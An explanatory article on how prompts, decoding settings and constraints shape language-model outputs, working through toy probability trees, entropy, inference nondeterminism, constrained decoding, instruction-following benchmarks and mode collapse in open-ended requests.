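# Random stories and fixed outputs: how prompts constrain what a language model writes, and whether it computes the answer in advance

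## How can one prompt produce many different stories?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write this way, one small piece at a time. The user's text is called the prompt, and the model's continuation is called the completion.

If you send "Tell me a story" to a chatbot in ten fresh conversations, you may get ten different stories, though real models' stories resemble one another more than you might expect. If you instead send "Reply with exactly this sentence: The cat sat on the mat" ten times, the same network returns that sentence every time.

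Whether a prompt produces a fixed reply or a different story each time doesn't show whether the model worked out the text before it began writing. An output can be fully determined before anything has computed it. For example, a program that prints the digits of pi one after another will print the same thousandth digit on every run, but it need not have computed that digit when it prints the first. It is a further claim that someone could predict the output by inspecting the network's internal numbers, and yet another that the network represents the output early and uses that representation to write. Distinguishing these claims requires knowing what happens between the prompt and the first word, most of which is arithmetic.

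### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The list usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run.

One run of the network over the text so far is a forward pass. At each token position, and in each of the network's layers, the forward pass computes a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers. A mechanism called attention combines information from earlier positions, never from later ones, so the hidden state at the last position can reflect the whole prompt. The network then multiplies that last hidden state by a stored set of weights and gets one score for every token in the list. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

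pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole list, and T is a setting called the temperature. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Since an exponential is never zero, every token gets some probability, even one that would be odd in context.

Hydari and Iqbal work through an example with four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes between the columns below.

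| Token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Token 2 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Token 3 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Token 4 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature exaggerates the leader's advantage and a high one shrinks it. The order of the tokens never changes.

The network only produces these numbers, and a separate, much simpler program called the decoder picks the token. The decoder can sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding. People usually call greedy decoding "temperature zero". Setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding. Top-p sampling is a common middle course. The decoder keeps the smallest group of most probable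 tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from the group.

Whichever rule the decoder follows, it appends the chosen token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the decoder picks a special token that marks the end.

### From single tokens to whole stories

At no point in this loop does anything draw a story. The decoder only ever draws a token. Yet the loop as a whole does draw a story, and it does so from a definite distribution over all possible stories. The reason is the chain rule of probability. Write x for the prompt and y for a completion with tokens y₁ to yₙ. Then

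P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

or, more compactly, P(y | x) is the product over t of P(y_t | x, y_before_t). Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it, and that is exactly what a forward pass supplies. *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026), a paper on decoding methods, draws the consequence: sampling tokens in turn from these conditional probabilities amounts to sampling a complete sequence from the model's distribution.

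This is easier to check in a toy model that can write only four stories. The model chooses the first word and then the hero, and the words in between do not matter. The first word is "Once" with probability 0.8 or "The" with probability 0.2. After "Once", the hero is a dragon with probability 0.75 or a fox with probability 0.25. After "The", these two probabilities are swapped.

| First word | Hero | Probability of the story |
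|---|---|---|
| Once | dragon | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
| Once | fox | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 |
| The | dragon | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| The | fox | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |

The four probabilities sum to one, and a dragon appears in 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 of the stories. The first forward pass outputs only 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities for the first word. Getting 0.65 requires combining them with the probabilities from the second step.

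Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) call a structure like this a sampling tree in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*. The root is the empty text, every node is a partial text, and every branch adds a token and is labeled with that token's probability. Real trees are far too big to write out. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible texts of twenty tokens.

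Suppose someone writes the four toy stories on a hundred slips of paper (60, 20, 5 and 15 of them) and draws one slip from a hat. The chain rule guarantees that the stories come out in the same proportions as they do from the tree, but it doesn't determine how they are produced. Drawing a slip settles the hero together with the first word, while the tree leaves the hero open after the first word. A reader who sees only finished stories can't tell which procedure produced them, however many they count, so evidence on whether a model plans has to come from something other than the statistics of its finished texts.

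The decoder's settings change the probabilities in the tree. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of "Once" over "The" go from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1, the odds of the more likely hero go from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1, and the probability of the most likely story rises from 0.60 to about 0.85. Top-p sampling with p = 0.8 removes every story that begins with "The", because "Once" reaches the threshold alone. Both heroes remain, because neither reaches it alone. Removing the stories that begin with "The" also raises the chance of a dragon from 0.65 to 0.75. Greedy decoding leaves only the story with "Once" and the dragon. Herbold and Lemmerich say that choosing a temperature in effect means choosing a different language model. That seems right for the probability of a whole story, since the chance of a dragon is undefined until the settings are fixed.

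Greedy decoding finds the most probable story in the toy tree, but it doesn't always do so in other trees. Suppose "Once" had probability 0.6 and then split evenly among ten stories, while "The" had probability 0.4 and always led to the same story. Greedy decoding would start with "Once" and end with a story of probability 0.06, missing the one with probability 0.4.

A user can also write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a documentation page for earlier Claude models, describes how to do this and have the model continue from those words. In the toy model, prefilling "The" starts the process one step down the tree and lowers the chance of a dragon from 0.65 to 0.25. The network computes the same probabilities for what comes next whether the decoder drew "The" or a person typed it, because it receives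 the same tokens either way.

Providers have begun to remove these controls. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default, and Claude Fable 5 rejects prefill. Anyone repeating the experiments below will mostly need an older model or one with downloadable weights.

### Counting the options

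"Many different stories" is vague, and the standard way to make it exact is entropy, which measures the spread of a distribution in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

For the toy tree, the first word contributes −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.722 bits. The hero contributes 0.811 bits after either "Once" or "The", since both cases split 75 to 25. The total entropy is the entropy of the first step plus the average entropy of the second step given the first, or 0.722 + 0.811 = 1.533 bits. Applying the formula directly to the probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15 gives the same figure.

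Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives an effective number of options, which is easier to picture. Here it is 2^1.533, or about 2.9, so the choice among the four possible stories is as uncertain as a fair choice among 2.9. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe this number as the size of a fair die that would be equally uncertain. They then average over the length of the text to get the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token. The toy tree has two steps, so its branching factor is the square root of 2.9, about 1.7.

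Nobody can list all the stories that a real model might write, so Yang and colleagues estimate the total from samples. They let the model write, add up the entropies of the next-token distributions that it passed through on the way, and average over many completions. On average this sum equals the entropy of the whole distribution. (For very long texts they switch to a cheaper approximation that uses only the probabilities of the tokens that came up.)

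For the request for an exact sentence, the same measure is close to 1. If a model gives the required sentence a probability of 0.999 and the same sentence inside quotation marks a probability of 0.001, the entropy is about 0.011 bits and the effective number of options is 1.01. By this measure, the two prompts differ in degree. Both define a distribution over completions, but one distribution has nearly all its weight on a single completion.

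This measure treats two stories that differ by a comma as two outcomes, so entropy can be high even when the plots are very similar. Herbold and Lemmerich deal with this by having the analyst state which differences matter before computing anything. If only the hero matters in the toy tree, there are two outcomes, with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, and the entropy drops to 0.934 bits, or 1.9 effective options.

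### Where the randomness enters

A network's weights do not change during ordinary use, and a forward pass is a long series of multiplications, additions and similar steps with no random element. The same tokens therefore produce the same probabilities. For example, the toy model computes 0.8 for "Once" every time it runs with the same prompt.

The variety comes from the decoder, which uses a random number between 0 and 1 for each draw. For the first word, a number below 0.8 gives "Once" and a number of 0.8 or above gives "The". After "Once", a number below 0.75 gives a dragon. If the two numbers are 0.37 and 0.52, the story begins with "Once" and has a dragon in it. If the second number is 0.91 instead, the story has a fox.

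Computers normally take such numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which produces a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence and therefore, if everything else matches, the same story. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script to demonstrate this. It loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small older model, gives both the same prompt and seed, samples from the fifty most probable tokens at each step, and checks that the two copies write identical text. So the prompt determines a sampled story only in combination with a list of random numbers.

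Hydari and Iqbal use this to correct the common belief that the network follows random lines of thought and reports one of them. A standard forward pass does not branch. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, often hidden from the user, and this reasoning can differ from run to run. But it also consists of tokens, which the decoder draws in the same way. If the reasoning covers three plots and the model then writes one of them, the random draws began well before the first visible word of the story.

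Servers cache intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that the network doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. These results are the vectors that attention uses, known as keys and values. The cache grows with the story, but it gives the model no separate place to store a plan. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that it holds no information of its own. Fixed operations compute the keys and values from the hidden states, so the cache can be thrown away and computed again. They tested this on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Each wrote 30 tokens by greedy decoding, with the cache and without it, and the tokens matched every time. Thirty tokens is a short test, but the argument is based on how the networks are built, so it applies to longer texts too.

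The weights and the tokens determine the hidden states, so everything the model carries from one step to the next could be recomputed from the text so far. The model therefore can't store a choice of hero separately from the text. But the hidden states computed from "Tell me a story" might already contain information about a dragon. If so, the network would recompute the same information each time it processed those words.

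### Why temperature zero is not perfectly repeatable

On real servers, greedy decoding often gives different completions for the same prompt, although by this account it should always give the same one. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

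All thousand completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so at least 72 must have come from completions with "Queens" that diverged later.

The cause is rounding in the forward pass, which contains an enormous number of additions. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

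The order of the additions can change between two identical requests because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding can differ even when the prompt is the same. The usual explanation is that a graphics chip has many cores working in parallel and adds up their results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab reject this explanation, with good evidence. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip gives exactly the same bits each time, and a typical forward pass contains no operation in which finishing order matters.

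This is usually harmless, because a change in the last digits will never overturn a lead as large as that of "Once" over "The". It matters when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in *Stochastic CHAOS*. A recipe calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, with "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A tiny numerical shift puts "butter" ahead, greedy decoding picks it, and the network continues a different text from then on. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation for token flips at temperature zero.

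A larger batch also doesn't necessarily change the output more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on the smaller model Qwen3-8B, again with greedy decoding. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the output diverged from the run-alone version at token 58, but in batches of 32 and 128 it matched. A test of one prompt isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

Engineers can remove the problem by forcing the software to add in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all thousand Feynman texts were identical. But a job on Qwen3-8B that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 in the first repeatable version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method.

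Joshi and colleagues think this effort has the wrong goal. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over completions, and that insisting on one canonical output per prompt hides most of it, including rare harmful completions that appear only when one samples many times. This is a sound warning against judging a model by its greedy output. In the toy tree, greedy decoding would produce a dragon story every time, even though 35 in 100 sampled stories are about a fox. But their objection applies to greedy decoding, which repeatable arithmetic does not require. A server with fixed rounding can still sample stories with the same variety as before, and a user who keeps the seed for a story can reproduce it.

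## How does an instruction narrow what the model will say?

Adding "about a fox" to "Tell me a story" gives the network a few more tokens to process, and it computes different probabilities from them. The network's weights and the decoder stay the same. Ideally, the extra words would condition the distribution over stories, in the sense used in probability theory. Conditioning would remove every story without a fox and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one.

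Two of the toy tree's four stories survive this. "Once" with a fox had a probability of 0.20 and "The" with a fox had 0.15, which makes 0.35 in total. Dividing each by 0.35 gives 0.57 and 0.43. In general, for a constraint C,

P(y | x, C) = P(y | x) / P(C | x) if the completion y satisfies C, and 0 if it does not

where P(C | x) is the total probability of all the completions that satisfy C. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, single out one property that separates conditioning from other ways of getting valid outputs: it preserves the relative probabilities of the texts that remain. The first fox story was 4/3 as likely as the second before the request, and it still is.

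The request mentions only the hero, yet it lowers the chance that the story starts with "Once" from 0.80 to 0.57, because stories that start with "The" are more often about a fox. According to *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a token's conditional probability at each step is proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance that the rest of the text will comply. For "Once" this product is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and for "The" it is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore match the conditional distribution only if its first probabilities already reflect a constraint on a later word. This doesn't settle how a network would arrive at such probabilities, since it might have learned only that replies to requests for fox stories begin with "The" more often than other stories do.

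With many instructions, such as "make it funny", some completions fit better than others. An ideal predictor multiplies the probability of each completion by a weight for how well it fits, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. By Bayes' rule, the weight is the probability that someone would have given this instruction if this completion followed. Suppose the user writes "preferably a fox", and dragon stories get a weight of 0.1 while fox stories get 1. The chance of a fox rises from 0.35 to 0.84, and the chance of "Once" falls to 0.63.

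Real models only approximate this ideal. When Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, about 90% of its strings did, compared with the 100% that true conditioning would have given.

The fox request lowers the entropy of the whole story from 1.533 to 0.985 bits, or from 2.9 effective options to 2.0. But it raises the entropy of the first word from 0.722 to 0.985 bits, because it takes probability away from the most likely opening. Conditioning can't raise entropy on average, where the average is over everything one might have learned. If the user had asked for a dragon, the entropy of the first word would have dropped to 0.391 bits. Weighting the two cases by how often each hero comes up gives 0.35 × 0.985 + 0.65 × 0.391 = 0.599 bits, which is below 0.722.

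A single condition can even raise the entropy of the whole story. If a model tells one story with probability 0.9 and each of ten others with probability 0.01, the entropy is 0.80 bits. If the user forbids the most likely story, ten equally likely stories remain and the entropy rises to 3.32 bits. A reader will then see far more variety, even though fewer stories are permitted.

### From any story to one exact text

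The requests below get stricter from top to bottom, and each one keeps the demands of the one before.

| Request | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A story | The kind of text | Hero, plot, length and wording |
| A story about a fox | The hero | Plot, length and wording |
| A fox story in exactly 50 words | The length | Plot and wording, as far as they fit |
| The same, with a given last line | The final words | How the story gets there |
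| One exact text | Every word | Nothing, except by mistake |

The set of permitted completions shrinks at every step, even where the entropy of some part goes up. The constraints also affect different parts of the text. A fox can appear anywhere in the story. Only the fifty-first word can break a 50-word limit, but the limit restricts how many characters and events the opening can introduce. A required last line formally allows any words before it, but most openings would lead to it badly. An instruction to output an exact text leaves one choice at each token, including the special token that ends the reply, so adding "Let me know if you need anything else!" after a correct sentence is a failure.

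One can measure how strict a request is by counting the attempts rejection sampling needs to meet it. This method lets the model write from the open prompt, discards any story that violates the constraint, and repeats until one passes. The stories that pass follow the conditional distribution exactly. On average this takes 1 / P(C | x) attempts, which for a fox in the toy tree is 1 / 0.35, or about 2.9. The method is impractical for an exact text. If a ten-token sentence had a probability of 0.1 at each token, it would take ten billion attempts on average. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that nothing guarantees a success within any given number of tries. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a faster version that is still exact and uses what failed attempts reveal about particular openings.

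Telling the model which sentence to write avoids this search, and the first sample will usually do.

### Four ways to force an output

Besides giving an instruction, a user or developer can prefill the start of the reply, mask forbidden tokens, or switch to greedy decoding. These methods affect the output distribution quite differently, though people sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

Prefilling conditions the model exactly on the beginning of a text, but it can't fix an ending. To force the word "fox" to appear, the user would have to write everything from the first word through "fox". Prefilling can also change how a model works. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) started a reasoning model's replies with an empty reasoning block. The model then answered directly, and its accuracy on grade-school math problems dropped by 18%.

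Masking happens in the decoder, where a program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before each draw and rescales the others. Developers use it mainly for outputs that other software must read, such as JSON, a common data format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that masking is widespread in commercial services, including OpenAI's.

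Constrained decoding is appealing because it gives a guarantee, which an instruction can't. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, one constrained-decoding program allows exactly those next tokens from which the text can still reach a valid end. In the extreme case, allowing only one token at each step will produce any chosen text from any network, even one with random weights. An exact output obtained this way is therefore no evidence of what the network computed.

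In the toy tree, a mask that forbids "dragon" when the story reaches its hero makes the hero a fox every time. Both "Once" and "The" can still lead to a fox, so the mask doesn't affect the first word. The probability of "Once" stays at 0.80, whereas conditioning on a fox would lower it to 0.57.

Greedy decoding leaves a single output, but the user doesn't choose which.

| Method | Chance of "Once" | Chance of a fox | Entropy of the story |
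|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.533 bits |
| Conditioning on a fox | 0.57 | 1 | 0.985 bits |
| Prefilling "The" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.811 bits |
| Masking "dragon" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.722 bits |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The table has no row for an instruction because the tree doesn't define how the model would react to extra words in the prompt. The conditioning row shows the best result an instruction could achieve.

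### What goes wrong with masking

The shift from 0.57 to 0.80 is a distortion, even though the reader gets a fox story either way. Dang and colleagues show the same distortion in a smaller case. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the constraint is that exactly one of them must be a 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely, so each should come up a third of the time. With masking, half the strings still begin with 1, and all of those must continue as 100. As a result, 100 comes up half the time, and 001 and 010 come up a quarter of the time each.

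The damage is worse when a token seems plausible but leads only to output the model would almost never write. Park and colleagues asked for a string that ends with a 1, using a mask that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. The first digit was about as likely to be 0 as 1, and after a 0 the mask forced the rest of the string to be zeros. Every masked string fit the format, but only 30% ended with a 1 as requested.

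Text can reach similar dead ends. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had a model continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. One masked continuation reached "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and had no good way to go on. The mask had allowed each group of letters because it was legal when added, even though finishing the word "mortgage" would break the limit.

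The computer-checked proof doesn't rule any of this out. A program that allows both "Once" and "The" in the toy tree is correct by the proof's standard, because a fox can follow either. The program checks only whether a valid ending exists, but conditioning requires knowing how probable valid endings are.

### Correcting the probabilities

Park and colleagues fix this by learning from earlier samples how much probability each opening loses to the mask. Their method, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), starts out as ordinary masking. In the toy tree, it initially treats both openings as certain to comply, so "Once" keeps its probability of 0.80. Suppose the first sample is the story with "Once" and a fox. Three quarters of the probability after "Once" belonged to the forbidden dragon, so the program reduces the weight of "Once" to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. "The" still has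 its full weight of 0.20, so the two openings are now equally likely. Once a sample has started with "The", the program reduces that weight to 0.15, which gives "Once" its correct probability of 0.57.

Two samples are enough here only because the tree has two openings. Park and colleagues tested their method on a set of small programming problems with Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, drawing 2,000 samples for each problem. On one problem, their method produced 1,588 correct solutions and masking produced 12. On another, the method converged slowly. It produced 69 correct solutions there, compared with 363 for masking, because masking happened to favor the most likely answer. Correcting the distribution helps when the model already gives good answers a high probability, and can take thousands of samples.

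Lew and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which works on many partial texts at once. Suppose the program starts 100 copies of the toy story, 80 with "Once" and 20 with "The". When the copies reach the hero, the program masks "dragon" and gives each copy a weight equal to the share of probability that remains, which is 0.25 after "Once" and 0.75 after "The". The weights add up to 80 × 0.25 = 20 for "Once" and 20 × 0.75 = 15 for "The". The program then draws a new set of copies in proportion to these weights, and about 57 in 100 begin with "Once", the correct share under true conditioning. In a long text it repeats this as the copies grow, so openings that lead to dead ends disappear and promising ones become more common. With enough copies, the result can get arbitrarily close to true conditioning. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* fixes the same error by keeping a record of past texts instead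 of comparing simultaneous ones.

Both corrections come after some text has already gone wrong. Dang and colleagues instead estimate in advance how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending, using a much simpler statistical model that they train to imitate the language model. They tested this look-ahead on database queries written by Llama-3.1-8B. With four partial texts per query, accuracy was 67.9%, compared with 65.4% for masking alone. With only one text, and so no resampling, the look-ahead was less accurate than masking alone, at 56.2% against 59.8%. In a speed test, the look-ahead made generation 3 to 10 times slower, while masking made it 8% slower.

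*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports larger gains from this approach, with smaller models outperforming larger ones and results improving as the samples came closer to the true conditional distribution. Still, as far as Dang and colleagues know, the constrained decoding systems in common use all mask token by token.

### Stories with up to 39 requirements

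*CS4*, an early benchmark by Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024), also tests what happens as the number of instructions grows. The researchers had GPT-4 write 39 constraints on plot, characters or style for each of 100 story ideas. From these they made 500 prompts, with 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints each. GPT-4 first wrote a basic story for each idea without seeing the constraints. Six models with about 7 billion parameters then had to revise that story to meet the constraints in about 500 words. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged how many constraints each of the 3,000 resulting stories satisfied and how coherent it was.

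Increasing the number of constraints from 7 to 39 cut the share that LLaMA-2 satisfied by about 35% and the share that Gemma satisfied by about 20%. The models also traded meeting constraints against coherence. Between 7 and 23 constraints, LLaMA-2's stories stayed about as coherent, but the share of constraints they met fell by 25%. A model given a long list of instructions can therefore still write stories that break some of them. These models are old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

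For the most part, adding constraints didn't make the stories less diverse. Atmakuru and colleagues measured diversity by the variety of short sequences of words and by self-perplexity, which reflects how many tokens the model was effectively choosing among as it wrote and so resembles the branching factor. With two exceptions, neither measure changed much between 7 and 39 constraints. The researchers suggest that unusual demands leave the model less training text to draw on but also offer more combinations of demands to satisfy, and that these effects cancel out.

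The experiment's design also suggests a simpler explanation. Even the loosest prompt contained a complete story and seven constraints, so most of the narrowing may have happened before the first measurement. Each model wrote only one story per prompt, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model's plots would vary across runs. As in the toy tree, the choice at an individual word can also widen while the set of permitted stories shrinks.

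### A constraint with no content

A prompt's formatting can narrow the range of stories a model writes, even when it doesn't describe the stories. When someone types a request into a chatbot, the software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared this layout with the instruction alone in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the story tasks, they sampled 10 replies to each of 512 prompts at temperature 1, turned each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, and computed the average distance between replies to the same prompt.

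Across five models and three sets of story prompts, the stories were more alike with the template in all fifteen comparisons. For Llama-3-8B, the average distance between stories was 0.33 with the template and 0.42 without it on one set, and 0.19 and 0.38 on another. Across all nine tasks, which included news items and travel tips, the bare instruction produced more varied replies in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Yun and colleagues asked for random news 1,024 times, the replies with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while those without it also covered sports, health and politics.

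They then tested variations of the template. Replacing its markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little, and even using the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept diversity well below that of the bare instruction. Raising the temperature made replies more varied with and without the template, but the increase was smaller with it. Asking a small Llama model to be creative raised the distance between its templated stories on one set from 0.33 to 0.34, while dropping the template raised it to 0.48.

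The effect of a chat template can be understood as conditioning. During post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the template's markers preceded an assistant's replies, so the model uses them as evidence about what comes next. A template can therefore make some plots much more likely without mentioning plot.

However, part of the extra variety probably comes from replies that do the job less well. A bare prompt weakens the assistant's habits, including following instructions. In a Llama model that Yun and colleagues trained themselves, dropping the template cut the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, from 31% to 16%, and accuracy on grade-school math from 39% to 24%. Replies with the template were also better in overall quality.

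### How reliably do models obey?

Prompts often specify a length, and models often miss it. When asked for CS4 stories of about 500 words, Gemma wrote a median of 488 words, Mistral 657 and one version of OLMo 843. Later benchmarks test this more systematically. LIFEBench, which *Length Value Model* (2026) describes, has 10,800 items that combine 360 tasks with ten target lengths and ask for a text of exactly, at most or at least the target length.

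Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, call precise length control a persistent challenge. It is hard partly because models write tokens while users count words. The researchers trained four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with a reward equal to one minus the relative error, so a 60-word story written for a 50-word request earns 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. The models also practiced counting the words in their own texts. Scores on three length benchmarks rose by 20.92 points on average, while scores for general abilities fell by 1.45. The method beat the best competing reinforcement learning method by only 4.59 points, which suggests that most of the gain came from rewarding the right length, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the models had lacked an internal sense of length.

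A mask could enforce the count by forbidding the end token until the model has written 50 words, then forbidding every other token. The text would always have 50 words, but it might stop in the middle of a sentence.

Reproducing an exact text is usually easier if it is a short, ordinary sentence, since the whole answer is in the prompt. But every token has to be right, so the chance of an error grows with length. If each token had a 0.999 chance of being correct, a ten-token sentence would come out right 99% of the time and a 1,000-token text 37% of the time.

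In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters copy passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as random strings that looked like security keys. The models failed in two main ways. Some replaced a token with a plausible wrong one, and others copied correctly but continued past the end of the passage. The correct token usually scored much higher than the alternatives, and the mistakes clustered where the gap was small. An add-on that adjusts the scores at such points raised the number of exact copies by about 35% without retraining the models.

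Much larger models can also fail when the text is chosen to be difficult. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, leading models of mid-2026, to copy strings made up of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, exactly. The strings ran from 128 to about 4,000 symbols, far fewer than the models can take in. All three got a substantial fraction wrong, and accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%.

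These strings were deliberately full of repetitions. Wen and colleagues suspected that a model copies by finding an earlier place in the text that matches the last few symbols it wrote and continuing with whatever came next there, rather than by keeping count of its position. This works for "The cat sat on the mat", where only "on" follows "sat", but in a long string of zeros and ones, the same few digits occur in many places and are followed by different digits. In a further test that supports this explanation, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The more of the repetition survived, the less accurately the models copied, even though a more regular string is easier to describe.

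They also trained small models with a different position encoding, which arranges the text in rows so that each symbol of the copy lines up with its original. A model with a single layer copied without error strings up to 1,000 times longer than any in its training.

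## Why do open requests so often bring the same few answers?

An open prompt permits millions of stories, but they aren't all equally likely. Language Log's *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*, a blog post from March 2023, records an early example. Bill Benzon had typed "Tell me a story" into ChatGPT between 30 and 100 times, in separate sessions, and repeatedly got stories about Jack, the beanstalk and the giant. Jack is a boy who trades a cow for beans in one version, a farmer who steals the giant's harp for his family in another, and a woodcutter who takes the beanstalk home to show his wife in a third. ChatGPT told other stories too, many of them with dragons, but none of the 100 to 200 stories that Benzon had collected from this prompt and a request for a hero story was sad.

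Researchers call this mode collapse: a model concentrates its probability on a few completions where many would be acceptable.

Names are easier to count than plots. *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* (Benji Smith, early 2026) describes an informal test that asked five Claude models for a random name tens of thousands of times. Across all five models and 36 versions of the prompt, 23.6% of the 18,503 replies to the request for a male name were "Marcus". On the plainest version, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 100 times out of 100. The decoder was sampling as usual, so the name's probability must have been close to one. If it had been below 0.97, the chance of getting "Marcus" 100 times in a row would have been less than one in twenty.

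Pooling the models' names also makes each model look more varied than it is. All the names together, male and female, had an entropy of 7.1 bits, equivalent to about 137 equally likely names. The two most varied models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, had about 6.3 bits each, or 79 names, and Sonnet 4.5 had 4.47 bits, or 22.

In half of the trials, Smith told the model to imagine the names of every culture and period as a flat, uniform distribution and to choose from that. Across the five models, this more than doubled the number of different names. But for Sonnet 4.5, it lowered the entropy of the names from 3.9 to 3.1 bits. With the simple prompt, its most common names had been ones like Marcus, James and Emma. With the longer one, 48% of its female names were Amara and 20% of its male names were Hiroshi. Like the request for a fox, the request for a uniform choice adds a few tokens that the model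 conditions on. Those tokens can make names from around the world more likely without making them equally likely.

Later models do the same. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, and the great majority of its answers were "Valparaíso, Chile".

### Counting repeated plots and ideas

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mention a bakery.

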